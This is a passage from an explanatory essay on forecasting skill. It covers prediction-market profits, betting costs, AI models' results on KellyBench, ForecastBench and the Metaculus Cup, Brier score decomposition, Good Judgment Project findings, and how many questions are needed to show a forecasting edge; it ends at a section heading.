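The winners on Polymarket also appear to be few. Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School describes a study of 1.7 million accounts in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* About 3% of accounts made profits persistently, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The majority of accounts generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the winners' profits. If this is right, the price mostly reflects the opinion of the best-informed traders rather than the average opinion, and it is much harder to beat than the typical trader.

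The typical Polymarket trader risks little. Pew Research Center (2026) examined 11,989 Polymarket accounts over six weeks in May and June 2026. The median user made 46 trades, the average trade was worth $6.50, and most users had modest gains or losses.

Profit alone doesn't identify the skilled minority. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed the study's test for skill, and about 60% of the lucky winners later began to lose.

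Markets can also beat professional forecasters. Since September 2025, Polymarket has offered contracts on whether a company's earnings will exceed the analysts' consensus. Gomez Cram reports that the day before an announcement, the market was right 78% of the time and the analysts 62%. But large American companies beat the consensus about three-quarters of the time, so someone who always answered yes might have done nearly as well as the market. *Financial Prediction Markets*, the paper on these contracts by Gomez Cram, Guo and colleagues, also compares the earnings that the market and the analysts expected, which is a better test, and again finds the market more accurate. The market's prices overreacted in the short term, which could give an edge to someone who waits for the overreaction to fade.

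### What costs do to a small edge

A bookmaker makes money by offering slightly worse odds than the probabilities justify. With a margin of 5.3%, each side of an even bet costs 52.65 cents per dollar paid out, or 105.3 cents for both. A bettor must therefore be right more than 52.65% of the time to make a profit. The table shows how the margin affects bettors who know the true probability and stake by Kelly's rule.

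| True chance of winning | Profit per dollar, fair odds | Profit per dollar, 5.3% margin | Growth per bet, fair odds | Growth per bet, 5.3% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | +2.0% | −3.1% | 0.02% | no bet |
| 53% | +6.0% | +0.7% | 0.18% | 0.002% |
| 55% | +10.0% | +4.5% | 0.50% | 0.11% |
| 60% | +20.0% | +14.0% | 2.01% | 1.09% |

A bettor who wins 60% of the time keeps a little over half of her growth, one who wins 55% keeps a little over a fifth, and one who wins 53% keeps about 1%. The 55% bettor would need about 620 bets to double her money instead of 140. These are the best cases, since a real bettor has to estimate the probability and will sometimes bet when she shouldn't.

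Costs on an exchange are less visible. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers on Kalshi on 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether American consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, so buying both would have cost 104 cents for a guaranteed $1. Kalshi also charged traders who accepted an offer a fee of 7 cents × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. With the fee, buying Yes made sense only for someone who put the chance above 33.5%, and buying No only for someone who put it below 26.6%. A trader whose estimate fell between those figures could not expect to profit by accepting either offer, even if that estimate was more accurate than every other trader's.

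She could have posted an offer of her own, and makers paid no fee at the time, but she would have had to wait for somebody to accept it. People who know more are especially likely to accept an offer that is bad for the person who posted it, as the makers in the Bezos market discovered.

### Five AI models against the bookmakers

KellyBench, the simulated season of English football that Grady and colleagues published in April 2026, tests whether AI models can find an edge larger than these costs. Each model had match results going back to 1993 and could write and run programs, but could not search the internet. Before each of the 120 matchdays, it saw bookmakers' odds from close to kick-off, when they reflect nearly all the available news. It could bet on the result or on whether there would be more than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, which could be as small as a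 penny.

All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost the least and Kimi K2.5 lost the most, at 89.6%. Three of the 25 attempts ended with a profit, of between 21% and 34%, and six ended with nothing. The same models lost money in their other attempts, so the three successes look more like luck than skill.

Grady and colleagues concluded that the main cause was poor forecasting. Every model's probabilities had worse log scores than the odds on the bets it placed. The two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were behind by 0.016 per bet, and the worst was behind by 0.080. By the identity for Kelly betting, a bettor with a deficit of 0.016 who staked the full Kelly amount would lose about 1.6% of their wealth per bet, even if the bookmaker took no margin. Most models had tested their methods on earlier seasons and found apparent profits, but the profits vanished when they bet on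 new matches.

The models handled change especially badly. Luton Town had just been promoted and had not played in the top division since 1992, so the records contained none of its top-division matches. Statistical models built on those records wrongly rated some bets as good value. One AI model identified this problem for Luton and stopped betting on its matches, but kept betting freely on the other two promoted teams. Seven attempts never updated their statistical model during the season, although new results arrived after each matchday. Attempts that kept adapting lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for those that never did.

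Some losses came from betting mistakes rather than poor forecasts. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program to calculate fractional Kelly stakes but never used it, and in one attempt it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. GPT-5.4 more sensibly reduced its bets to pennies in one attempt after finding that it wasn't beating the odds.

The researchers also scored the models' strategies against a list of good practices they drew up with advice from people who had worked at betting funds. The best model earned only 26.5% of the points. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the list, its returns improved. This suggests better methods would help, but it doesn't show that any method could have overcome a 5.3% margin.

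### Why a good edge doesn't last

A profitable forecaster tends to shrink her own edge when she trades on it, because her purchases push up the price. In the inflation market on Kalshi, she could have bought only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts at 32 cents each. The next $3,336 worth cost 33 cents each, and any beyond that cost more. If she thought the chance was 35%, a few thousand dollars would have bought most of the contracts worth buying.

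She can try to find more markets instead, and here AI has an obvious advantage over people. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, but Astral Codex Ten gives no trading records to support the claim. The founder said he couldn't do it again, because his system had already taken the easy money and other bots had begun competing for the rest. His money would have had to grow almost fivefold a month on average. Another seven months at that rate would have brought him more than $100 billion, while Gomez-Cram puts trading in all prediction markets at $13 billion a month at the end of 2025.

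The claim is at least consistent with research on small markets. A person might spend hours finding and researching one mispriced contract, and then be able to bet perhaps a few thousand dollars on it. A program can check hundreds of contracts a week, which makes small edges worth betting on. As more people run such programs, prices should become more accurate, and each program's edge should shrink even if its forecasts keep improving. A forecaster's advantage then depends less on how good her forecasts are than on whether other people can make the same ones.

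### Whether financial markets underprice transformative AI

The markets for government bonds and large companies' shares are so big that a forecaster with an edge could bet almost any amount. If those markets misprice AI, trading on the error would be far more profitable than any bet on Kalshi. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, considers this possibility. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect public information.

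They looked at *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, saving is pointless. Either belief should raise interest rates. In a simple textbook model,

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

If impatience is 1%, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies 21%. But in January 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded only about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was not close or the market was badly wrong. If the market was wrong, people who expected AI soon could profit by borrowing at low fixed rates or betting that bond prices would fall. If the yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at maturity rose from 1.5% to 5%, its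 price would fall by almost two-thirds.

Low rates are good evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was likely within a decade or two, but much weaker evidence that they gave it no chance. Suppose growth might stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 20% for the next twenty. If investors were certain of this, the 30-year rate in the textbook model would be 15%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the rate would be only 5.2%, and with a 10% chance it would be 3.3%, barely above the 3% for ordinary growth. The rate rises so little because a bond's price averages its value in the two futures, and almost all of that value comes from the future in which growth stays slow. The model's figure for ordinary growth was already twice the actual rate, so nobody could use the model to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

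Some readers of the essay made a more basic objection, that bond traders may not have thought about transformative AI at all. Prices can reflect only what traders consider, and the few who expected it soon may have had too little money to move prices. Traders may also have overlooked covid early in the pandemic. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, about when Crawford was starting to take precautions. A believer in efficient markets would answer that traders are paid to find such errors. But traders who bet on an event decades away can't collect if everyone dies, and even otherwise they may wait years for others to agree with them while paying interest.

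Expectations about AI could even push interest rates down. People who fear losing their jobs to machines may save more, and so may people who think owning capital will matter more than working. The textbook formula leaves this out, so rates could be low even when people have strong but conflicting expectations.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how bond yields moved around major AI releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). If a release convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. Long-term yields instead tended to fall around the releases of 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In the researchers' economic model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely.

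The result is hard to interpret because there were few major releases in those two years and other economic news affected yields in the same weeks. Investors may also have expected more from some models than they delivered, in which case a fall in yields would reflect mild disappointment rather than a low opinion of AI's future. The study measures changes in expectations, so it can't establish whether they were too low to begin with.

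Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AGI soon, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in 2024 and started a hedge fund of the same name that bets on this view. The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 returned about 6%.

The gain could reflect an edge, or it could reflect taking a lot of risk in an industry that happened to do well. Suppose a fund concentrates on AI and its returns typically vary by 40% a year, or about 28% in half a year. With no skill, it would beat the index by 41 points in roughly one half-year out of 14. Many funds bet on AI, and newspapers write about the ones that win. Even if Aschenbrenner foresaw more than other investors, his profit would show only that he was right about which companies would become more valuable in those months, which he could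 have been without being right about AGI.

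## How forecasters become slightly more accurate

Fees and competition eliminate most of a small advantage, so the source of extra accuracy matters. Forecasters can gain some accuracy by correcting their own habits, but the rest requires knowing more. The Brier score combines both effects, which can be separated with simple algebra.

### What a Brier score contains

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to fifty events, of which 35 happen, and 20% to fifty others, of which 15 happen. Group her forecasts by the probability she stated. For each group, let f be that probability and o the share of events that happened, and let b be the base rate over all hundred questions, which is 50%. Then, averaging over all the forecasts,

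Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

Her *calibration error*, (f − o)², is 0.01, because she was 10 points off in both groups. Her resolution, (o − b)², is 0.04, because events happened 20 points more often than the base rate in one group and 20 points less often in the other. The difficulty of the questions, b(1 − b), is 0.25, the highest it can be. Her score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

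If she had said 70% and 30% instead, her calibration error would have been zero and her score 0.21. To make this improvement, she needed to know only how her earlier forecasts had turned out, not anything more about the events.

A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, but his Brier score is 0.25 because his forecasts have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Always stating the base rate gives him no edge over others who know it, though it may help him against a crowd that ignores it.

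To get below 0.21, our forecaster has to tell apart events that she now considers equally likely. Suppose she learns enough to divide the fifty events at 70% into 25 with an 84% chance and 25 with a 56% chance, and the fifty at 30% into 25 with a 16% chance and 25 with a 44% chance. Her expected score falls to 0.19, an improvement twice as large as the one she got from better calibration. She needs information about the events to find those probabilities, because she can't get them from her own record.

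A forecaster's resolution can't exceed the variation in the true probabilities. The error that remains at that limit is the irreducible uncertainty. Since nobody sees the true probabilities, a forecaster with poor resolution can't tell from her score whether she missed something or there was nothing more to know.

### Correcting forecasts from one's own record

Restating 80% as 70% is called *recalibration*. A common method is to raise the odds to a power, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% means odds of 4, and 70% means odds of about 2.33. Raising the odds to the power 0.61 turns 80% into 70% and 20% into 30%, so a single number corrects both of our forecaster's groups. A power below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which helps overconfident forecasters, while a power above 1 moves them away from 50%.

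The right power has to be estimated from past results, and a short record can mislead. If her fifty events at 80% had an 80% chance, 35 or fewer would still happen about 6% of the time. For both groups together, the chance of a result this poor is only about 1%, so she has good reason to think she is overconfident. The correction can also make extreme forecasts worse. If her forecasts of 99% had been right 99% of the time, the same power would make them less accurate by turning them into 94%.

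A forecaster's record on one subject may also be a poor guide to correcting their forecasts on another. Someone who was slightly overconfident about elections might be very overconfident about AI benchmarks, as Hypermind's forecasters were in 2021. The correction is most reliable when the new questions resemble the old ones, which happens less often when the world is changing fast.

Recalibration usually only removes a disadvantage, because a well-calibrated crowd has already made the same correction. It can give a forecaster an advantage when the crowd has a known bias. For example, a forecaster who has noticed that long shots on Kalshi are overpriced can recalibrate the market's prices and get a more accurate forecast than the market without learning anything about the events.

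### The Good Judgment Project

The best experiments on improving forecasts were part of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams and a control group forecast hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics, whose answers would be known in more than a month but less than a year. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project won, according to AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project and recruited thousands of volunteers online.

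Tetlock says the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, which seems to mean that its Brier scores were that much lower. Several methods contributed, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Training has the cleanest evidence because researchers randomly chose who received it. In about an hour, participants learned to start from base rates, average several estimates, distinguish calibration from resolution and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that training lowered Brier scores by 6% to 11% and helped in all four years. For a forecaster with a score of 0.22, that is a reduction of about 0.013 to 0.024. Some of the improvement was indirect, since trained people also made more forecasts per question.

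Working in teams helped too. Tetlock reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, but that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the "wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. The 10% figure matters more for measuring an edge over the crowd, because any group can beat its typical member by averaging its members' forecasts. To show that discussion helps, a team has to beat the average forecast of people working alone.

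Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, in teams together. Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and the superforecasters' teams beat the markets by another 15% to 30%. If we can combine these comparisons, the superforecasters' teams had Brier scores roughly 40% to 50% lower than a simple crowd's. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the next year, which luck alone would almost never produce in a group that small. Talent explains only part of their success, because the project had also given them better colleagues.

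Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a comparison that Mellers and her colleagues published in 2015. Superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary participants predicting 60 days ahead.

Superforecasters also seemed to benefit from making fine distinctions between probabilities. AI Impacts reports that rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5 points made them less accurate, though a correction to its article suggests the figure may have been 10. The loss is tiny either way, since rounding to the nearest 10 points typically adds about 0.0008 to a Brier score, and rounding to the nearest 5 adds only a quarter of that. Rounding matters far more near 0% and 100%, where it can turn a cautious forecast into a claim of certainty.

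### Updating often

The most accurate participants spent more time on their forecasts and revised them more often. Revising helped partly because the scoring averaged each day's standing forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, two people start at 30%, and on day 40 some news justifies 80%. Lower scores are better, and if the event happens, the person who revises at once averages 0.22 while the one who forgets to revise averages 0.49.

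Nobody assigned people at random to update often, though, so we can't tell how much a careless forecaster would gain by doing it. People who revise often may also be better informed or more interested in the question. Tetlock has said that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, but AI Impacts could find neither the data behind this claim nor an explanation of how he measured that commitment.

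### Pushing averages away from 50%

The project did not submit the plain average of its volunteers' forecasts. It pushed the average further from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*.

Extremizing, which means moving the average forecast further from 50%, can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose five people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had all five would arrive at almost 99%, but the average of the five forecasts is still 70%. If all five people had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast worse.

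Real groups fall somewhere in between. Squaring the odds turns 70% into about 84%. If 84% is the correct probability, extremizing improves the expected Brier score by about 0.02, but if 70% was correct, it worsens the score by the same amount. A group therefore has to learn from earlier questions how much to extremize. Groups that share everything they know should need to extremize less, because each member's forecast already includes the others' evidence.

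The project's data suggest that such adjustments improve accuracy a lot. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that prediction markets beat the simple average of forecasts people had submitted directly. But the submitted forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been more accurate, then recalibrated the result. How hard a crowd is to beat therefore depends on how its forecasts are combined.

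### Less noise, less bias or more information

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2021) later asked why training, teamwork and selecting top forecasters had worked. They separated three possible causes. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low, such as expecting too many wars. *Noise* is scatter in the forecasts that is unrelated to what happens, as when somebody says 60% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday without learning anything new. *Information* is how closely the forecasts vary with the outcomes. The researchers found that reducing noise played a surprisingly consistent part in all three methods.

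Noise can worsen a forecaster's score as much as poor calibration. If her estimates typically miss what her evidence justifies by 10 points in either direction, the noise adds 0.01 to her Brier score. Averaging four independent estimates of the same question would cut that to 0.0025, although few people can forget their earlier answers well enough to make independent ones.

The finding is less encouraging for someone who wants to beat a large crowd, because averaging the crowd's forecasts has already removed most of their random error. A one-hour course can make someone a much better forecaster than her colleagues without giving her any edge over a market price.

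### Reference classes with few precedents

Trained participants could tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only comparing the question with similar past cases, known as a *reference class*, was associated with significantly better accuracy. Tetlock recommends starting from how often such cases turned out a certain way, then adjusting for what is different about the present case.

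People often object that the world is changing too fast for this. In world politics, they have usually been wrong within the year or so that the tournament covered. With new technology there may be no successes to count, but even a run of failures is useful. If something has not happened in n years, and we began with no idea how likely it was in any one year, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

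m/(n + m + 1)

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. One of its reasons for doubt was that researchers had failed for 50 years to make a vaccine. Applied to those 50 years, the formula gives about a 22% chance that somebody makes one in the next 14. To halve the rate of colds, the vaccine would also have to work against most of the roughly 200 viruses that cause them, and many people would have to take it for a mild illness. The AI's answer was 7%. An AI from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since all three may have reasoned from the same facts.

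The formula assumes that research continues at its old pace. If AI made research ten times faster, 14 years would count as 140 and the 22% would become 73%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of that should raise the 22% to about 27%. So a forecaster can allow for fast change and still use the reference class, but she has to use something other than the old cases to estimate how likely that change is.

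Starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly may fail when the subject is AI progress itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top forecasters, both people and AI systems, have repeatedly underestimated this progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Scott Alexander counts this as another failure, and suggests that the method may do worse here than relying on one big idea, such as the regular improvement of AI with more computing power. Others think forecasters have made a single large error that affects every question, because AI abilities rise together.

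The right correction depends on which of these explanations is true. If the method is at fault, forecasters should use a different reference class, such as how much scores rose in each past year, instead of how often anyone had solved a problem of that kind. If they were unlucky once, raising all their forecasts could make them too high just as progress slows.

### Short questions about a distant event

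A forecaster who waits decades for an answer learns nothing about her mistakes in the meantime. She can instead ask short-term questions whose answers are evidence about the distant one. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to some event in 2040 and chooses an indicator that will be settled next year. She thinks the indicator has a 60% chance of happening if the 2040 event will happen and 30% if it won't. By Bayes' rule, she should raise her forecast to 33% if the indicator happens and lower it to 12.5% if it doesn't.

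Her forecast will still average 20%, but her expected Brier score for the distant event improves from 0.16 to 0.15. An indicator with a 95% chance of happening if the distant event will happen, and a 90% chance if it won't, would improve the score by less than 0.001, because the indicator will probably happen either way. Many AI benchmarks may be indicators of this kind, since the scores in the 2025 survey gave little support to either side's view of the long term.

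The method depends on the 60% and the 30%, which are *conditional forecasts*: each predicts one thing on the assumption that another is true. These are harder to check because only one of the assumptions comes true. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and replay the game many times. They can then compare a conditional forecast with what happened under each assumption, though a game is far simpler than a society.

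### Dated updates

Writing down each forecast with its date prevents a forecaster from remembering her old opinion as closer to the truth than it was. It also lets her check whether she changes her mind too much. If her probabilities make good use of the evidence, each change is unpredictable from the earlier ones, and the squared changes from her first forecast p until the question settles should add up, on average, to

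p(1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 50%, its squared changes, including the final move to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.25 on average. Suppose a forecaster moves from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, 75% and 30%, and the event doesn't happen. Her total is about 0.67. One such question proves little, but the same pattern over many questions would mean she was overreacting to news. A total far below p(1 − p), where p is her starting probability, would suggest that she had not moved enough or had been too sure at the end.

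Keeping a forecast steady when news breaks can be as valuable as updating it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023. Traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The company chose the example itself, but it is what we would expect from people who have learned how often dramatic news changes a policy.

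Good Judgment's essay *Not So Fast* also praises superforecasters for giving a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance while markets put it in the low 90s. This is less impressive, because saying 100% instead of 93% improved the Brier score by only 0.005, and the log score would have been minus infinity if the cut had not come.

### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

AI systems can follow most of this advice more thoroughly than people can. They can search for base rates on every part of a question, forecast several times without remembering earlier answers, and update daily. In 2024 they were still clearly worse than the best human forecasters, but the gap has shrunk quickly.

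The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which combines *dataset questions*, generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, with *market questions*, taken from forecasting websites and prediction markets. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. AI models had already overtaken members of the public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the difference at 0.017 and extended the trend to predict that AI models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin from January 2026 to November 2027.

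AI parity with superforecasters seems to have come a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI from a named developer to do so. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute says the results fit equality better than an AI lead.

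Good Judgment objects that the human scores date from 2024. To compare newer AI systems with them, the institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, and this adjustment becomes less reliable every year. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. If teamwork had improved their score by 10%, as it did for ordinary forecasters, the score would have been about 0.008 lower. AI systems improve by that much in about half a year, so they would still catch up, but later.

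A more serious problem is that AI systems can copy the crowd, which earns a good score but gives no advantage over it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see. The superforecasters' results on market questions also rest on only 57 settled questions, which count for as much in the overall score as their 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the best AI's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters' in April. An AI had passed them by July, which suggests that this part of the test is quite noisy or that systems had learned to use prices better.

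### AI forecasters against professionals and in the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. It selects ten Pros, people with excellent records on the site, and the ten AI bots that forecast best on other questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. According to Metaculus, the Pros have three days and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots can't see. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

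Each question's score is calculated by dividing the probability the bot team gave to what happened by the probability the Pro team gave it, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. The score is therefore a difference in log scores, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The table also shows what each score would mean if all the questions were yes-or-no. The latest figure is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

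| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Probability bots gave the outcome, compared with Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

Someone who used the bots' forecasts to place Kelly bets at market prices equal to the Pros' forecasts would typically have lost roughly the amount in the last column per bet, by the identity for Kelly betting. They would have gone broke quickly in 2025 but hardly noticed the loss in summer 2026.

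The spring result comes from 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. For the summer, Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of about 6 points either way, so either team could have been somewhat better in both seasons. Individual people still did well. Pros took six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 together scored −12.08 in the summer, far below the ten best. Hundreds of weak bots that make similar mistakes can outweigh the good ones. More computation seemed to help. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight models on the same prompt with both normal and extended reasoning, and the extended version scored higher every time.

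On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reports. In the spring, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's AI had come third. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that good AI forecasting doesn't depend on expensive secret methods, but luck plays a large part in a single season of about fifty questions. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

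In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with Preseen says he used to think AI lacked the judgment people acquire from living. He now thinks people often use judgment in place of research they don't have time to do, while an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Like people, it still sometimes misapplies probability, misses connections or is too confident.

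That kind of advantage comes from information, so it can improve resolution and help a forecaster beat a crowd that hasn't done the research. But the crowd can now buy the same research cheaply. FutureSearch sells forecasts for a few dollars each and produces them in about ten minutes, while one from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

### Whether AI will go past the best people

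Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of using extinction estimates in policy, have predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible, so people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They think chess is different because human limitations left machines plenty of room to do better.

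So far the prediction has held. The Pros on Metaculus are a trained team, and the best bots have only matched them. But we would also see this if AI were about to pass them. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. That slowdown could be the start of a plateau or due to chance.

The Metaculus questions also cover many subjects besides geopolitics, including sport, business and petrol prices. An AI lead on those other subjects would not refute the prediction, and a draw across all the questions might hide a human lead on elections. ForecastBench's dataset questions are even less relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't define "meaningfully", so both sides might claim to be right if the lead were two or three points.

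If the simple tools allowed in the prediction include AI forecasts, people can always copy them and the prediction can hardly fail. Many top forecasters already use AI for research, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, treats his firm's system as another professional whose opinion helps improve his own. A fair test would compare AI with people who can use ordinary search and statistics programs but not an AI forecaster.

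Alexander expected in July 2026 that another year of results would give a good idea of whether AI was levelling off, and that two years would be decisive. That seems optimistic if the true lead turns out to be small. The margin of error for one season is about 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about nine seasons of the same size, or about three years, because Metaculus completes only three seasons a year.

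## What a track record can prove

Metaculus would need about three years to measure a small difference between its bots and its Pros, even though both teams answer the same questions under fixed rules. Most people who claim to forecast better than others have a shorter and messier record. How much a record can prove depends on how many separate questions it contains and who decided what to include.

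### How many questions it takes

Take again an event with a true probability of 60%, on which a forecaster says 60% and the crowd, here a market price, says 50%. Her Brier lead is either 0.09 or −0.11 on each question, and it averages 0.01. The standard deviation of that lead, which measures how far luck typically moves it on one question, is

0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098

Over n independent questions, luck typically moves the average lead by 0.098/√n, known as its standard error. People commonly treat a lead as more than luck when it is at least two standard errors above zero. For an average lead of 0.01, that takes

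n = (2 × 0.098/0.01)² = 384 questions

If the forecaster always states the true probability p and the market is always off by d, the same calculation gives n = 16p(1 − p)/d². Halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The table assumes that the market's probability is always 50%.

| True probability, which she states | Average lead | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | 1,584 |
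| 60% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 162 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 48 |

A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. One season could therefore confirm an edge of about 25 percentage points, which hardly anyone could have over a crowd of good forecasters.

Even 384 questions may be too few, because her expected lead would be exactly two standard errors and bad luck would leave her short of the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing it, she would need about 775. The calculation also assumes that her forecasts are exactly right. If she said 65% when the true probability was 60%, her average lead would fall to 0.0075, luck would move her score more, and she would need 1,536 questions instead of 384.

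In 2010 MacKay won his department's 64-match World Cup forecasting tournament by an average of 0.002 per match. The runner-up had simply submitted probabilities calculated from bookmakers' odds. MacKay reckons that we can be confident a winner is the best forecaster only if the margin is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

People who recruit forecasters work with far fewer than 384 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. A participant in the Good Judgment Project says in Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky guessers.

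A hundred questions can be enough for recruiting because ordinary participants differ from one another much more than a good forecaster differs from a good crowd. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* reports that, over 100 questions, someone whose probabilities are typically 15 points from the truth has about a 75% chance of beating someone who is typically 20 points away. If the gap is 10 points, the chance is about 92%. A recruiter can also tolerate some mistakes, since a team will still be good if a few of its members were merely lucky. Someone deciding whether to trust one person can't average out mistakes like that.

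### Questions that share their luck

These numbers are correct only if the outcome of one question has no bearing on the others. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) considers blocks of questions in which every question in a block has the same outcome. If each block has four questions, 384 questions provide only as much evidence as 96 independent ones.

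They also give an example in which correlation makes a perfect forecaster look bad. In an election version, a party has either a 25% chance in each of 100 districts or a 75% chance in each, depending on the national mood. If both moods are equally likely and nobody can predict which it will be, 50% is the right forecast everywhere. One rival says 25% everywhere and another says 75%. Whichever of them guesses the mood correctly will average a Brier score of about 0.19, while the perfect forecaster gets 0.25. Someone who treated the districts as independent would put that rival's lead at almost three standard errors, although the rival made only one lucky guess.

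Differences in question difficulty are easier to deal with, because they cancel out when everyone answers the same questions. MacKay says there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments, even after adjusting for how often the events happened.

The forecasts also have to be made at the same time. Suppose the market gives an event a 50% chance in January and 90% in March, and the event happens in April. Someone who said 85% in March has a Brier score of 0.02, far better than the 0.25 for the market's January price. But the market's March price scored 0.01, which is better than his forecast. If a tournament ignores timing, people can improve their scores by waiting.

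### Why the winner is often not the best

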